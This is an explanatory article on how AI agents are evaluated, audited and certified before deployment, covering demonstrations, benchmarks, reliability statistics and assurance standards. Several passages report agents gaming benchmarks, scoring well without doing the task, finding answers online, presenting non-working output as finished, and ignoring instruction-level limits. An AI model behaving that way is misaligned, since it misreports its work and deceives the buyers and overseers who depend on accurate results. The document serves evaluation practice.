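# Audits and formal certification of AI agents before deployment

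## What AI agents, audits and certificates are

An AI agent is a language model together with its instructions, tools, permissions, memory and human checks, and it takes actions in several steps. It may look up a record, decide what to do next, send a message and make a payment. An agent may act on its own mistake, for example by sending a wrong payment, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer has no effect until a person acts on it. Companies that release or buy agents therefore want evidence of how an agent will behave before they let it spend money, change records or run code. This evidence includes demonstrations, benchmark scores, audits, statistical limits on the failure rate, mathematical proofs and certificates, and each supports a different kind of claim.

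Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reported on 6 December that AI laboratories had agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. An agreement to hire an auditor leaves open what the auditor examines, which criteria the auditor applies, and what a favourable report would justify believing.

### The parts of an agent

Researchers have not settled on one definition of an agent. Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?*, summarise a workshop of more than 40 experts, where some accounts turned on tool use, some on the capacity to perceive, plan and act, and some on continual learning. They recommend treating agency as a matter of degree and asking what a system can do and how it fails. For that purpose a list of parts is more useful than a definition. Take an invented agent that handles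 refunds for an online shop. It consists of:

- a model, which the shop rents from an AI company and which interprets each message and chooses the next step
- instructions, a page or two of text that sets out the agent's role and the shop's refund policy
- tools, the programs that the model can call: one reads customer messages, one looks up orders, one makes payments
- permissions, which let the agent read orders without editing them and pay out up to $200 without approval
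- memory, in the form of notes from earlier conversations with the same customer
- human checks: any refund above $200 goes to an employee, who decides on it and makes the payment.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), separates an agent's action-space from its autonomy. The action-space is the range of actions open to the agent, which depends on its tools and permissions. Autonomy is the degree to which the agent decides for itself how to reach a goal, which depends on its instructions and on human involvement.

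How well the $200 limit holds depends largely on where the shop puts it. The shop could write "never refund more than $200" into the instructions, but *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) points out that limits of this kind work only with some probability, and that an agent can ignore them in unusual or hostile situations. The shop could instead put the limit in a runtime monitor, a program that checks each proposed action against rules while the agent runs. The monitor would block a $250 payment whatever the model had written.

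Changing any part of an agent gives the assessor a different agent to assess, even if the model stays the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three such changes to Claude Code, the company's programming agent, in spring 2026. Anthropic lowered the default setting for how much the model reasons before it answers. It shipped a memory change with a bug that made sessions keep losing their earlier reasoning once they had been idle for an hour. Then it added an instruction to keep the text between tool calls to 25 words or fewer. Users complained that the agent seemed forgetful and less intelligent, but the interface that outside software uses to reach the same models was unaffected. The word limit had passed several weeks of internal testing. Engineers found a 3% drop in performance only when they ran a broader set of tests while removing lines of the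 instructions to see what each one did.

Changing only how an agent's memory is handled can greatly change its score. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, GPT-6 Astra at its highest reasoning setting scored 62.7% with software that carried forward only the notes the model chose to keep, and 98.6% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. At the low setting, the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported the same effect for an earlier model, whose score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in the higher number, but ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, found the pattern too. Puzzle games probably reward memory more than refund requests do, so the gap may not be as large for an agent working for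 a shop.

The relevant changes to the refund agent would look routine. The AI company might update the model, someone in customer service might rewrite a paragraph of the refund policy, or a technician might give the order tool permission to edit. Benthall and Clark (2025) argue in *Validity Is What You Need* that an agent is an application, so its users must validate it themselves, however well the underlying model performs in general. IMDA recommends that organisations decide in advance which changes trigger a review, and suggests a lighter review for small refinements to the instructions. The Claude Code episode gives some reason to doubt that last suggestion, since one line of instructions was enough to do damage.

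Memory also makes copies of one agent diverge. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "agent instance" for the agent as it exists for a particular user, with its own history, tools and memory. Testing the refund agent with an empty memory does not test the instance that holds two years of notes on a quarrelsome customer.

### Three claims about the refund agent

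Suppose the vendor tells the shop that the agent can handle a refund, fails on fewer than 1 refund in 100, and never pays more than $200.

A single successful refund shows that the agent can process one, but it is almost no evidence that the agent will handle the next thousand correctly. Tabassi and colleagues describe the field as being at a "Wright Brothers" stage, in which impressive results under controlled conditions fall well short of the reliability that sustained use requires.

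To measure an agent's failure rate, evaluators count its failures on a set of test cases. They must first define a failure. A payment to the wrong person certainly counts, and turning down a valid request may count too. Someone must also score the cases, and *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that deployment decisions can vary with the judge, the sample of tasks and the software that runs them. The test cases must come from the right test distribution, which is the population of situations to which the result will apply. A count from polite messages about broken lamps does not extend to furious ones about missing parcels. Given a suitable count, a statistician can calculate a statistical bound, which is a limit on the failure rate that is valid at a stated confidence.

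Scores for single steps are a poor substitute for a score on the whole task. Benthall and Clark calculate that an agent that is 90% accurate at each of four steps gets the whole sequence right about 66% of the time (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). Suppose the refund agent reads the message, finds the order, applies the policy and makes the payment, each correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors. It would fail on about 4 refunds in 100 (0.99⁴ ≈ 0.96). To fail on only 1 in 100, it would have to get each step right about 99.75% of the time.

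No number of passed tests can establish that an agent will never do something. An agent that has issued a thousand refunds without overpaying could still overpay on the next. Chan and colleagues advise that a certificate contain only claims about what people can feasibly know, and they give a bound on whether an agent will ever violate a safety constraint as an example of a doubtful claim. The $200 claim avoids this problem if the payment software enforces the limit, because an engineer can then examine that software, or prove something about it, without predicting what the language model will write. The claim that the agent never refunds a customer who lied about the damage can't be checked this way.

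Even the $200 claim needs a specification, an exact statement of what the agent must do and must never do. The limit could apply to each payment or to the total paid on one order. If it applies only to each payment, the agent could pay $150 twice for the same order without exceeding it.

### The words for evidence

Most of the terms used for audits and certificates are older than AI agents. *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary standard from the international standards organisations ISO and IEC, uses that term for any process of showing whether a product, service, person or organisation meets specified requirements. The term covers audit, attestation, certification and accreditation. Demonstrations, benchmarks and formal verification come from software. Benchmark scorers and auditors often work from traces, the recorded sequences of an agent's inputs, decisions, tool calls and results.

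| Term | Meaning | For the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | A showing of the agent at work on tasks chosen by the party that presents it | The vendor shows it refunding a $40 lamp |
| Benchmark | A fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems | It completes 91 of 100 customer-service tasks; a rival completes 88 |
| System audit | A structured examination of the whole agent, and of the organisation that runs it, against stated criteria, ending in a report | An auditor compares its permissions and traces with the written refund policy and reports two breaches |
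| Attestation | A statement, after a review and a decision, that something meets specified requirements | The vendor signs a statement that the agent meets the shop's requirements |
| Certification | A certifier's formal statement that a named system or organisation meets a published standard | A certifier states that version 3.2 meets a published standard for payment agents, if one existed |
| Accreditation | Recognition by a higher body that an auditor or certifier is competent and impartial | A national body examines the certifier and never looks at the agent |
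| Formal verification | Mathematical proof that a model of a system (here a mathematical description) satisfies a specification | A proof shows that the payment program, as described, rejects every request above $200 |

An agent can fail an audit, so "audited" does not mean "passed". In ISO/IEC's scheme, attestation comes later, after someone has reviewed the evidence and decided that it is sufficient. The attestation does not by itself provide a legal or contractual guarantee. A shop that lost money through a certified refund agent would have to check what its contract provided.

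Standards documents also use some of these words differently. In ISO/IEC standards, "demonstration" means the whole process of showing that something meets its requirements, not just a sales presentation. "Verification" means using objective evidence to confirm that a claim is true, usually a claim about past events or results. A vendor that advertises a "verified" agent may therefore have a proof, or may have had someone check the records.

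### Who does the assessing

ISO/IEC classifies assessments by the assessor's relation to what is being assessed. A vendor that tests its own refund agent performs a first-party assessment, and if it then vouches for the agent, its statement is called a declaration. A shop that tests the agent before buying it performs a second-party assessment, because it has a user's interest in the agent. Regulators and consumer groups that act for users are also second parties. A third-party assessor is independent of the vendor and has no user interest in the agent, and only this kind of assessor can certify it.

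An assessment by an outside consultant is still first-party if the consultant acts on the vendor's behalf and under its control. The auditors that the AI laboratories have promised will be external, but whether they count as third parties depends on who controls their work.

Accreditation is a check on the certifier's competence. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) does not require certifiers to be accredited, so a genuine certificate can come from a body whose competence nobody has examined. ISO itself issues no certificates, so a company that calls itself "ISO certified" got its certificate from another organization.

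### Certifying a company and certifying an agent

A certificate may concern an organisation's management or a product's behaviour, and buyers can easily confuse the two. *What is certification?* (2021), from the IAF, a former international accreditation body, notes that people most often associate certification with ISO 9001 and ISO 14001, which are standards for managing quality and environmental impact. Accredia, Italy's accreditation body, requires certifiers of management systems to follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, whereas a separate standard, ISO/IEC 17065, covers certifiers of products, processes and services.

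A management certificate for the refund agent's vendor might confirm that the vendor assigns responsibility for risks, records incidents and reviews changes before release. Certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard for AI, are of this type, and SOC 2 reports also cover a company's controls. A vendor could meet all these requirements and still sell an agent that fails on 1 refund in 20. To learn the failure rate, the shop needs evidence of how the specific version of the agent handles the shop's cases with the tools and permissions it will have.

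Management evidence is still useful because agents change. Once the vendor edits the instructions of version 3.2, the shop can learn little about the new version from the old test results, but it can learn more from the vendor's procedure for testing such edits. Anthropic's remedies after the Claude Code faults were largely procedural, including a broad suite of tests for every change to the agent's standing instructions. Chan and colleagues warn that auditing developers and cloud providers could achieve little if large numbers of users modify and deploy agents themselves, as a shop does when it rewrites its refund agent's instructions.

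### Aircraft, medical devices and cars

Some industries have long verified software before release under published standards, and Tuan and Sanyal summarise the main ones. DO-178C, for aircraft software, has five levels of rigour. At the top level, developers must show by testing that each condition in a program's decision can change the result on its own. IEC 62304 sorts medical-device software into safety classes A to C. ISO 26262 grades the safety requirements of car systems from A to D, and its methods include fault injection and formal verification. Tuan and Sanyal find no equivalent standard for AI agents in business.

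Existing certification schemes are hard to copy for AI agents, partly because an agent's output varies. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) notes that the US aviation authority requires flight-critical software to be deterministic, meaning that the same input must always produce the same behaviour. The study ran 15 models five times on each task of two benchmarks, with the randomness setting at zero where the model offered one. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it in every run. One benchmark simulated customer service, including refunds, and the most common violation there was a wrong charge or refund. The customer service results rest on only 26 tasks. The study also predates GPT-6 Astra, so current rates may well be better.

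An agent's input is also open-ended. A refund agent receives whatever customers type, whereas a flight computer receives sensor readings within known ranges. Rabanser and colleagues found that many models coped well with technical faults, such as a tool timing out, but were sensitive to harmless rewording, like "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". Model checking, which proves properties by exploring every state a system can reach, is also hard to apply to agents because it assumes well-defined rules for how one state leads to the next, which Tuan and Sanyal say language-model agents lack.

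Updates can also make an audit out of date before it is finished. Claude Code went through its three harmful changes in about six weeks, so the results of a verification process that took months would have applied to an agent that had since changed.

Part of the older approach transfers to AI agents. Tuan and Sanyal propose that assessors first fix an operating envelope, meaning the actions, subject areas, rules and degree of autonomy within which they have assessed the agent. A trace complies only if every step in it stays within the envelope. The refund agent's envelope might allow it to read orders and pay up to $200, limit it to goods from this shop, and require it to have an identity check before any payment and to send doubtful cases to an employee. The program that enforces the payment limit is ordinary software, and the methods of the aviation and car industries suit it well enough.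 Those methods are much less useful for assessing the language model's judgement of whether a customer's story entitles them to a refund.

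## What a demonstration can and cannot show

Buyers often see an agent for the first time in a demonstration. Suppose the vendor of the refund agent plays the shop's manager a video in which the agent handles five customers in a row without a mistake. The manager concludes that it will do the same for the shop. For that to follow, several other things have to be true:

- the five refunds were correct, and did not merely look correct
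- the shop's requests are like the five in the video
- the agent usually performs as well as it did in that run
- the shop's records, tools and customers are like the vendor's
- the agent had no help that the shop will lack.

Any of these can be false even if the vendor has faked nothing.

### Whether it worked at all

An agent can write "your refund is on its way" after sending the money to the wrong card or not sending it at all. The manager can find this out only from the payment records.

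*Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (Husain, Flath and Whitaker, 2025) describes a trial of Devin, a programming agent, by programmers at Answer.AI, an AI research company. They asked Devin for a small example of a colour theme for web pages, and it produced a page that looked finished. When they tried to modify the theme, they found that it did nothing and that the colours came from the default settings.

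Very impressive results need checking most. *Building and evaluating AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, 2025) discusses a claim that an agent had made programs for graphics chips up to 150 times faster. A closer analysis found that this implied a speed 30 times the chip's theoretical maximum. The agent had found a way to score well without delivering the improvement.

### The choice of tasks

Two tasks that look alike to a viewer can differ greatly in difficulty for a machine. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives DeepMind's own figures for a humanoid robot, which succeeded 92% of the time at unscrewing a light bulb and 36% of the time at screwing one in. A truthful video of the unscrewing would lead most viewers to assume that the robot could change a bulb. Similarly, the refund agent's vendor can show the agent handling a claim for a broken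 lamp with a receipt and a clear photograph, and leave out the customer who paid partly with a gift card and has already returned half the order.

A 60% success rate can also mean either that the agent has a 60% chance of succeeding on any request, or that it always succeeds on six kinds of request out of ten and always fails on the other four. In the second case, the vendor can demonstrate one of the six kinds live, and the agent will succeed every time. Only a request from the other four kinds would reveal the weakness.

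### The best of twenty takes

Suppose the agent has a 60% chance of completing each task, and one result does not affect the next. Its chance of completing five in a row is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. A vendor that records one attempt will probably have no clean run to show, but one that records 20 has about an 80% chance of getting at least one (1 − 0.922²⁰ ≈ 0.80). Extra attempts often cost little, and nobody outside the company sees the discarded ones.

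| Success rate on each task | Chance that one run of five is clean | Chance of at least one clean run in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.2% | 5% |
| 60% | 8% | 80% |
| 80% | 33% | over 99.9% |
| 95% | 77% | over 99.9% |

The strength of a clean run as evidence therefore depends on the number of attempts, even though the footage could be identical. If the vendor made a single attempt, a 95% agent was about ten times as likely as a 60% agent to produce the video, so the manager has good reason to favour the higher figure. If the vendor kept the best of 20, the ratio drops to about 1.25, and the video hardly helps distinguish the two agents.

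A live demonstration is better evidence than a recorded one, because the vendor cannot discard a failure that the audience has just watched. The vendor may still have selected the requests, for example by rehearsing 30 the day before and bringing only the five that went well.

### Prepared settings and hidden help

The vendor's test shop probably has tidy order records, one currency and tools that always respond, while the real shop may have duplicate accounts and a payment service that times out on busy days. Preparation for a demonstration can also include teaching the agent the task. Assembly Magazine quotes a Mercedes-Benz executive as saying that employees had passed on their production knowledge to Apollo, a humanoid robot, by operating it remotely. Such teaching is legitimate, but another factory would need to know how much more the robot would need to handle that factory's parts.

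Help during the task is harder to spot. A vendor employee might approve doubtful payments off screen or restart the agent when it gets stuck. Even help that everyone knows about affects the cost. In Answer.AI's first trial, Devin took about an hour to move data from one web service to another, including a few minutes in which a person set up access with Devin's guidance. That much help is worthwhile for a job done once, but a shop with 500 refunds a day could not spare a few minutes on each.

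### Devin and the uncounted failures

Cognition launched Devin in March 2024 as a fully autonomous software engineer. The company had raised $21 million from investors, and it released a video in which the agent completed a paid job from Upwork, a site for freelancers. Only selected users had access at first, and Answer.AI's programmers could find few detailed accounts of anyone using Devin.

The programmers later spent a month giving Devin 20 tasks of their own. It succeeded at 3 and failed at 14, and the other 3 were inconclusive. The first two tasks both succeeded, so if the programmers had stopped there, they would have reported a perfect record. If the order had been random, the chance of two successes at the start would have been about 1.6%. They had probably begun with easier tasks, as people trying a new tool tend to do. Buyers who run a short trial can mislead themselves in the same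 way, even when no vendor chooses the tasks.

A smaller trial had similar results. *Testing Devin* (2024), by an engineer at the AI company Liquid AI, reports one full success and one partial success in ten tasks, at a cost of $212. The full success was on the simplest task.

Cognition's own benchmark result gave a fairer idea of Devin than its video did. The company reported that Devin resolved 13.86% of the real software problems in a benchmark called SWE-bench, about three times the rate of earlier systems. In Answer.AI's test, Devin completed 15% of 20 tasks. The two rates are close partly by luck, since the tasks were different and 20 are too few to measure a rate precisely, but anyone who had planned around the 13.86% would not have been surprised by Answer.AI's result.

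The Answer.AI trial has weaknesses too. Several failures involved the company's in-house tools, which other buyers would not use. The programmers also seem to have decided what counted as success as they went along. They passed one research task even though its sample code was not fully correct, because they had only wanted the general idea. When another task turned out to be impossible, they marked it inconclusive, even though Devin had spent more than a day on it without recognising the problem. A stricter judge could have reported 2 successes and 16 failures from the same work.

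These counts are now out of date. By April 2025 the Liquid AI engineer had changed their mind about the agent. *Thoughts on Devin after four months* (2025) compares using Devin to giving each engineer three to five interns and calls $500 a month a good investment, though Devin still failed when tasks became slightly more complex. Agents have since taken on far harder work, including a famous problem in mathematics.

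### When one success is enough

Choosing the best attempt does not weaken an existence claim, which is only that something can happen or has happened at least once. A reliability claim is about how often it happens. Kapoor similarly distinguishes capability, which is what a system can do at least once in many attempts, from reliability, which is whether it consistently gets the right result. His example is an assistant that orders food correctly 80% of the time. It clearly has the capability, but a household that orders five meals a week would get all five correct in only about one week in three.

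OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, is a clear example of an existence claim. It shows that a fluid starting at rest, under a smooth force, can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company set groups of agents to work on every open Millennium Prize problem, famous questions that each carry a $1 million prize, and on some other problems. When agents solved a related question about fluids without viscosity, OpenAI moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes. Its researchers encouraged the groups to try different approaches and passed useful findings between them. A group of about 10,000 agents reached the proof 88 hours after the first agents started.

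OpenAI tried many problems, backed the most promising one and announced the success, which would be a hopeless way to measure reliability. This selection does not weaken the proof, however. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to put the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each logical step, and Scientific American wrote that this check "all but guarantees its correctness". Mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the prize problem, but they do not have to trust the agents or the company.

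The result does not show how likely the agents are to solve the next problem. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported that OpenAI put the cost of this one at "millions of dollars". More than half of the roughly 300 billion tokens (word fragments) that the agents produced went to other problems. Someone who wanted a different theorem could not tell from this result whether the same money would buy it.

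It is also harder to establish that the agents found the proof without outside help, which Lean cannot show by checking the proof. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on a proof for months, has serious questions about how OpenAI reached one so fast. OpenAI says that it started work after hearing rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved, and that neither its researchers nor its agents saw Buckmaster's work before its release. It says it cannot rule out that anonymised data from the use of its products helped to improve its models.

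Picking one success from thousands of attempts is safe only if the check is sound. Suppose a checker wrongly accepts 1 bad answer in 1,000. Among 10,000 bad answers, about ten would pass, and any of them could be presented as a convincing success. Kapoor notes that the tests in two well-known coding benchmarks accept some incorrect programs, so extra attempts can make a wrong answer more likely to pass.

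### A browser that "kind of works"

In January 2026 Cursor, which makes a programming tool, described an experiment in which agents ran for nearly a week and wrote more than a million lines of code for a new web browser. Willison notes in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026) that at the end of each cycle of work, another agent judged whether the project was complete.

Cursor's post included a video and a link to the code. Two days later, the pseudonymous developer embedding-shapes (2026) reported in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* that the code would not compile, meaning that the computer could not turn it into a program that runs. The developer checked the last 100 saved versions and found none that compiled cleanly. Cursor's post had not identified a working version or given build instructions, so outsiders could not reproduce the video.

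Claims about Cursor's browser grew stronger at each step, although the evidence stayed the same. The critique concedes that Cursor never explicitly said the browser worked. The company described "meaningful progress" in its post, and its chief executive, Michael Truell, wrote that the browser "kind of works". His message drew over 6 million views, according to *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026). The headline of The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm tackles one of software's hardest problems* included the phrase "a working browser".

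Cursor's agents probably had written something that could display a web page. A passage of Willison's post that Conffab reprinted on 20 January describes the browser displaying Google's home page mostly correctly, with badly styled buttons and a huge plus icon near one of them. A week later, Willison raised his forecast and now expected that by 2029 a small team with AI assistance would have built a browser fit for everyday use. Cursor could have avoided most of the argument by naming one version that compiled and explaining how to run it.

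### Ninety-six per cent of what?

A demonstration with a reported success rate is stronger evidence than a single success but weaker than a proper test. In November 2026, Google DeepMind reported a 96% success rate for its new robot model, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026). It had worked with the robot maker Apptronik and with Mercedes-Benz to put Apollo 2 humanoid robots on production lines in Hungary and Germany, where they picked loose metal brackets out of bins and placed them in containers. This is much better evidence than a video, because the setting was a real factory and the reported result includes some failures.

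*DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, notes that DeepMind did not disclose how many trials it ran, how long the task took or how fast the line moved. A robot that succeeds in 24 of 25 trials has the same 96% success rate as one that succeeds in 960 of 1,000. At 95% confidence, the first result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to nearly 18%, and the second with one of up to about 5%.

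The meaning of the 96% figure also depends on its unit. If it is the rate for each bracket, and a container takes ten, the robot would fill only about 66% of containers without an error (0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.66). If it is the rate for whole containers, the robot's accuracy per bracket is well above 96%.

The 96% figure also applies to only one task. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) lists the same model's success rates on other tasks: 93% for closing a toolbox lid, 75% for taking down a hanging mug and putting it on a table, and 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. Google DeepMind describes the trial as a proof of concept, which seems right. A factory manager considering the robots would still need to know what happens in the other 4% of attempts, and whether the robot detects the failures.

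### Turning a demonstration into a test

The shop can get much better evidence from the same vendor in an afternoon if it changes who makes the choices.

A shop that is considering an agent should supply the test tasks itself. The manager could draw 50 past requests at random from the shop's records, without removing the awkward ones, and keep them from the vendor until the test begins. An agent with a 60% success rate would probably fail about 20 of them. The agent should work on a copy of the shop's order system, with the same permissions it will have after deployment and without help from the vendor's staff.

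Both sides should write down what counts as success before the first run. For a refund, this might mean that the payment records confirm that the right person received the right amount and that the decision followed the policy. The definition also has to cover cases that people would otherwise argue about afterwards, such as whether passing a difficult request to an employee counts as a success, a failure or a separate category. If a request is impossible to fulfil, the correct result is for the agent to recognise this and stop.

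The vendor should then report every run, including crashes and restarts, and the version of the agent used. Fifty runs without a failure would still be too few to support a claim of fewer than 1 failure in 100, so the shop may want a longer trial written into the contract. A full list also lets readers judge the results for themselves. Answer.AI published all 20 of its tasks with a description and a verdict for each, so a reader who thinks the half-correct research should count as a failure can change the total.

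## What benchmark scores and behavioural tests measure

A shop can build a small benchmark by drawing 50 past requests at random, deciding in advance what counts as success, and reporting every run. Published benchmarks apply the same idea to tasks that anyone can run, so buyers can compare agents from different vendors.

### How an agent benchmark works

A benchmark for refund agents would need an environment, in this case an imitation shop with orders, payment records and working tools. Each task would give the agent one customer's request, often with a second language model playing the customer. A scoring rule would then compare the final payment records with the correct ones. A budget would limit the steps, time or money the agent could use on each task. The software would reset the shop between tasks so that one refund could not affect the next.

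A benchmark improves on a vendor's demonstration because the vendor does not choose the tasks, failures count towards the result, and competing agents face the same requests. Developers also use benchmarks to check whether an update has broken something. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) points out that a sudden drop matters more for this purpose than the score itself. It is much harder to use a score to predict how an agent will behave in a particular shop.

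### Passing without doing the task

An agent's work may end in a message, a program or a changed database, which makes it harder to mark than a multiple-choice exam. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two flaws in agent benchmarks. A benchmark lacks task validity if an agent can complete a task without the ability the benchmark targets, or cannot complete it despite having that ability. It lacks outcome validity if a pass does not mean the agent completed the task.

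τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, had a striking fault of the first kind. Some of its airline tasks ask for something that the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse. An agent that returned empty responses passed these tasks too, although it had read no rules and looked up no tickets. It scored 38%, ahead of an agent built on GPT-4o. A refund benchmark would have the same fault if many of its requests were invalid and the scoring rule checked only that no money had moved. To earn the pass, the agent should also have to look up the order and give the customer the right reason.

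Zhu and colleagues examined ten popular agent benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in how they reported results. The effect on scores varied widely. An agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, without completing a single job, whereas faulty text matching inflated scores on WebArena, a web-browsing benchmark, by only about 5%.

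The researchers turned their findings into a checklist for benchmark designers, which includes keeping the answers out of the agent's reach and looking for odd patterns in trial runs. If an agent fails only the easy tasks, those tasks may be broken, and if it passes only the hard ones, it may have found a shortcut. When the researchers applied the checklist to CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, they reduced its overestimation of agents' performance by 33 percentage points. Some newer benchmarks follow the checklist. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) describes one in which a separate agent computes every score on data that the tested agent never sees, and another agent inspects each trace for cheating. The benchmark's designers acknowledge that they still lack results from human researchers for comparison.

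### Practice tasks and the price of retries

Held-out tasks are tasks that developers never see while they build an agent. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, found that many agent benchmarks held out too few tasks or none at all, which let developers fit their agents to the test, sometimes without meaning to. The refund agent's vendor might notice that the agent fails three benchmark tasks about gift cards and add an instruction that fixes only those three. The score would rise, but the agent would be no better at handling refunds for customers who pay by instalments.

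The same study showed that developers could make an agent more accurate by letting it retry. It compared three elaborate agents, which debugged their own code or reflected on their mistakes, with very simple strategies on 164 short programming problems. One simple strategy ran the model again, up to five times, whenever its program failed the example tests, with a little more randomness each time. The best elaborate agent was not significantly more accurate than this strategy, and one of the three cost over 50 times as much. The comparison was needed to tell where the elaborate agents' accuracy came from. The elaborate agents used GPT-4, and the researchers acknowledged that planning and reflection might help more on harder problems.

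*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) later reported cost as well as accuracy for nine models on nine benchmarks, in 21,730 runs. On one web-browsing benchmark, running all the tasks cost $171 with one agent and $1,577 with another, although their accuracy differed by only two percentage points. In 21 of 36 comparisons, making a model reason for longer did not improve its accuracy.

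The researchers also used a language model to search the traces, and found behaviour that the scores did not show. In eight cases an agent found the answer to its task online, in a published dataset or paper. An agent supplied with τ-bench's code had real benchmark tasks among its worked examples, so the researchers discarded its results. Other agents booked flights with the wrong credit card. Web benchmarks give a score of zero to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a customer's card details, although the consequences for a shop would be very different.

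### Once in eight tries, or all eight

Evaluators use two measures when they run each task several times. Pass@k is the chance that an agent succeeds at least once in k tries, and pass^k is the chance that it succeeds in all k. If tries are independent and each has a 90% chance of success, pass@8 is almost 100% (1 − 0.1⁸) and pass^8 is about 43% (0.9⁸).

Pass@k suits tasks where one success in k attempts is enough, such as finding a computer-checked proof. It would overstate the reliability of an agent that issues refunds, because a wrong payment leaves the account before anyone can try again.

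A benchmark score of 90% does not determine either measure:

| How the agent reaches 90% | Pass@8 | Pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| A 90% chance on every task | almost 100% | 43% |
| Certain success on 9 tasks in 10, certain failure on the tenth | 90% | 90% |

Either agent would have about a 43% chance of serving eight randomly chosen customers without a mistake. The second is still the better purchase, because the shop can find out which requests it gets wrong and send those to an employee, whereas someone would have to check every payment the first one handles.

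Recent reruns suggest that consistency depends heavily on the model. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) ran two models twice on the same arithmetic problems under identical conditions, with the randomness setting at zero. The larger model, Mistral-Large-3, got 5 of 516 questions right in one run and wrong in the other, and the smaller, gpt-oss-20b, did so on 34 of 432. Rabanser and colleagues' earlier finding that agents often fail tasks they have already solved therefore still holds for some models, even on school arithmetic.

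### The setup behind a score

In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. That run used a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, the model scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

Both numbers are valid because the two setups measure different things, as ARC Prize explained when the same gap appeared with GPT-6 Astra. The standard setup compares models through the same minimal interface, while the adapted one measures what a model can do with the memory features its maker built for it. The adapted result is more relevant to a buyer whose agent will use those features.

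Comparing scores across the two setups can be misleading. OpenAI gave 7.8% as the official result for the earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra's best score on the adapted setup was 99.9%, about 92 points higher, but about 37 of those points come from the change of setup. The newer model must account for much of the improvement, because GPT-5.6 Sol scored far lower than GPT-6 Astra even with similar memory features. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* attributes the higher score to the software around the model (the harness), but its headline overstates the case.

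Faults in the software that serves a model can also distort its score. In a chemistry test by Adeniji and colleagues, gpt-oss-20b got 52% of the questions right if every failed run counted against it. Many runs had failed because the server could not read the model's requests to use a tool, and the model scored 97% on the runs that the server handled correctly. The higher score is more useful for comparing models, while a company that planned to use the same server would need the lower one.

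Agents' rankings seem to change less than their scores when the setup changes. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) analysed eight benchmarks and 33 versions of the software around the model. When that software changed, old results predicted the agents' new scores poorly but their order well. Rankings do sometimes change. In the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's tests, Claude models did better with one web-browsing framework and OpenAI's models with another. The shop could reasonably use a benchmark to choose three agents for a trial, but an agent that scored 91% may not get 91% of the shop's refunds right.

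Ndzomga also found that evaluators can rank agents with 44–70% fewer tasks by keeping only those that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents passed. Such a test is even less suitable for forecasting, because it leaves out the easy requests that make up most of a shop's daily work and the very hard ones that may cause its worst losses.

### The benchmark's customers and the shop's

If half the tasks in a refund benchmark are simple returns, on which an agent succeeds 98% of the time, and half are disputes, on which it succeeds 84% of the time, its score is 91%. The same agent would succeed about 97% of the time in a shop where 90% of requests are simple returns, and about 88% of the time in one where 70% are disputes.

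If a benchmark publishes separate results for each kind of request, a shop can correct for the difference between the benchmark's mix of requests and its own, but not for requests that the benchmark lacks. *Beyond Benchmark Islands* (Qi, Li et al., 2026) argues that the missing cases are often rare and damaging ones, such as deliberate manipulation or a failure that spreads from one tool to the next. In the paper's own qualitative assessment, seven well-known benchmarks were weakest at covering operating limits, social context and the severity of consequences.

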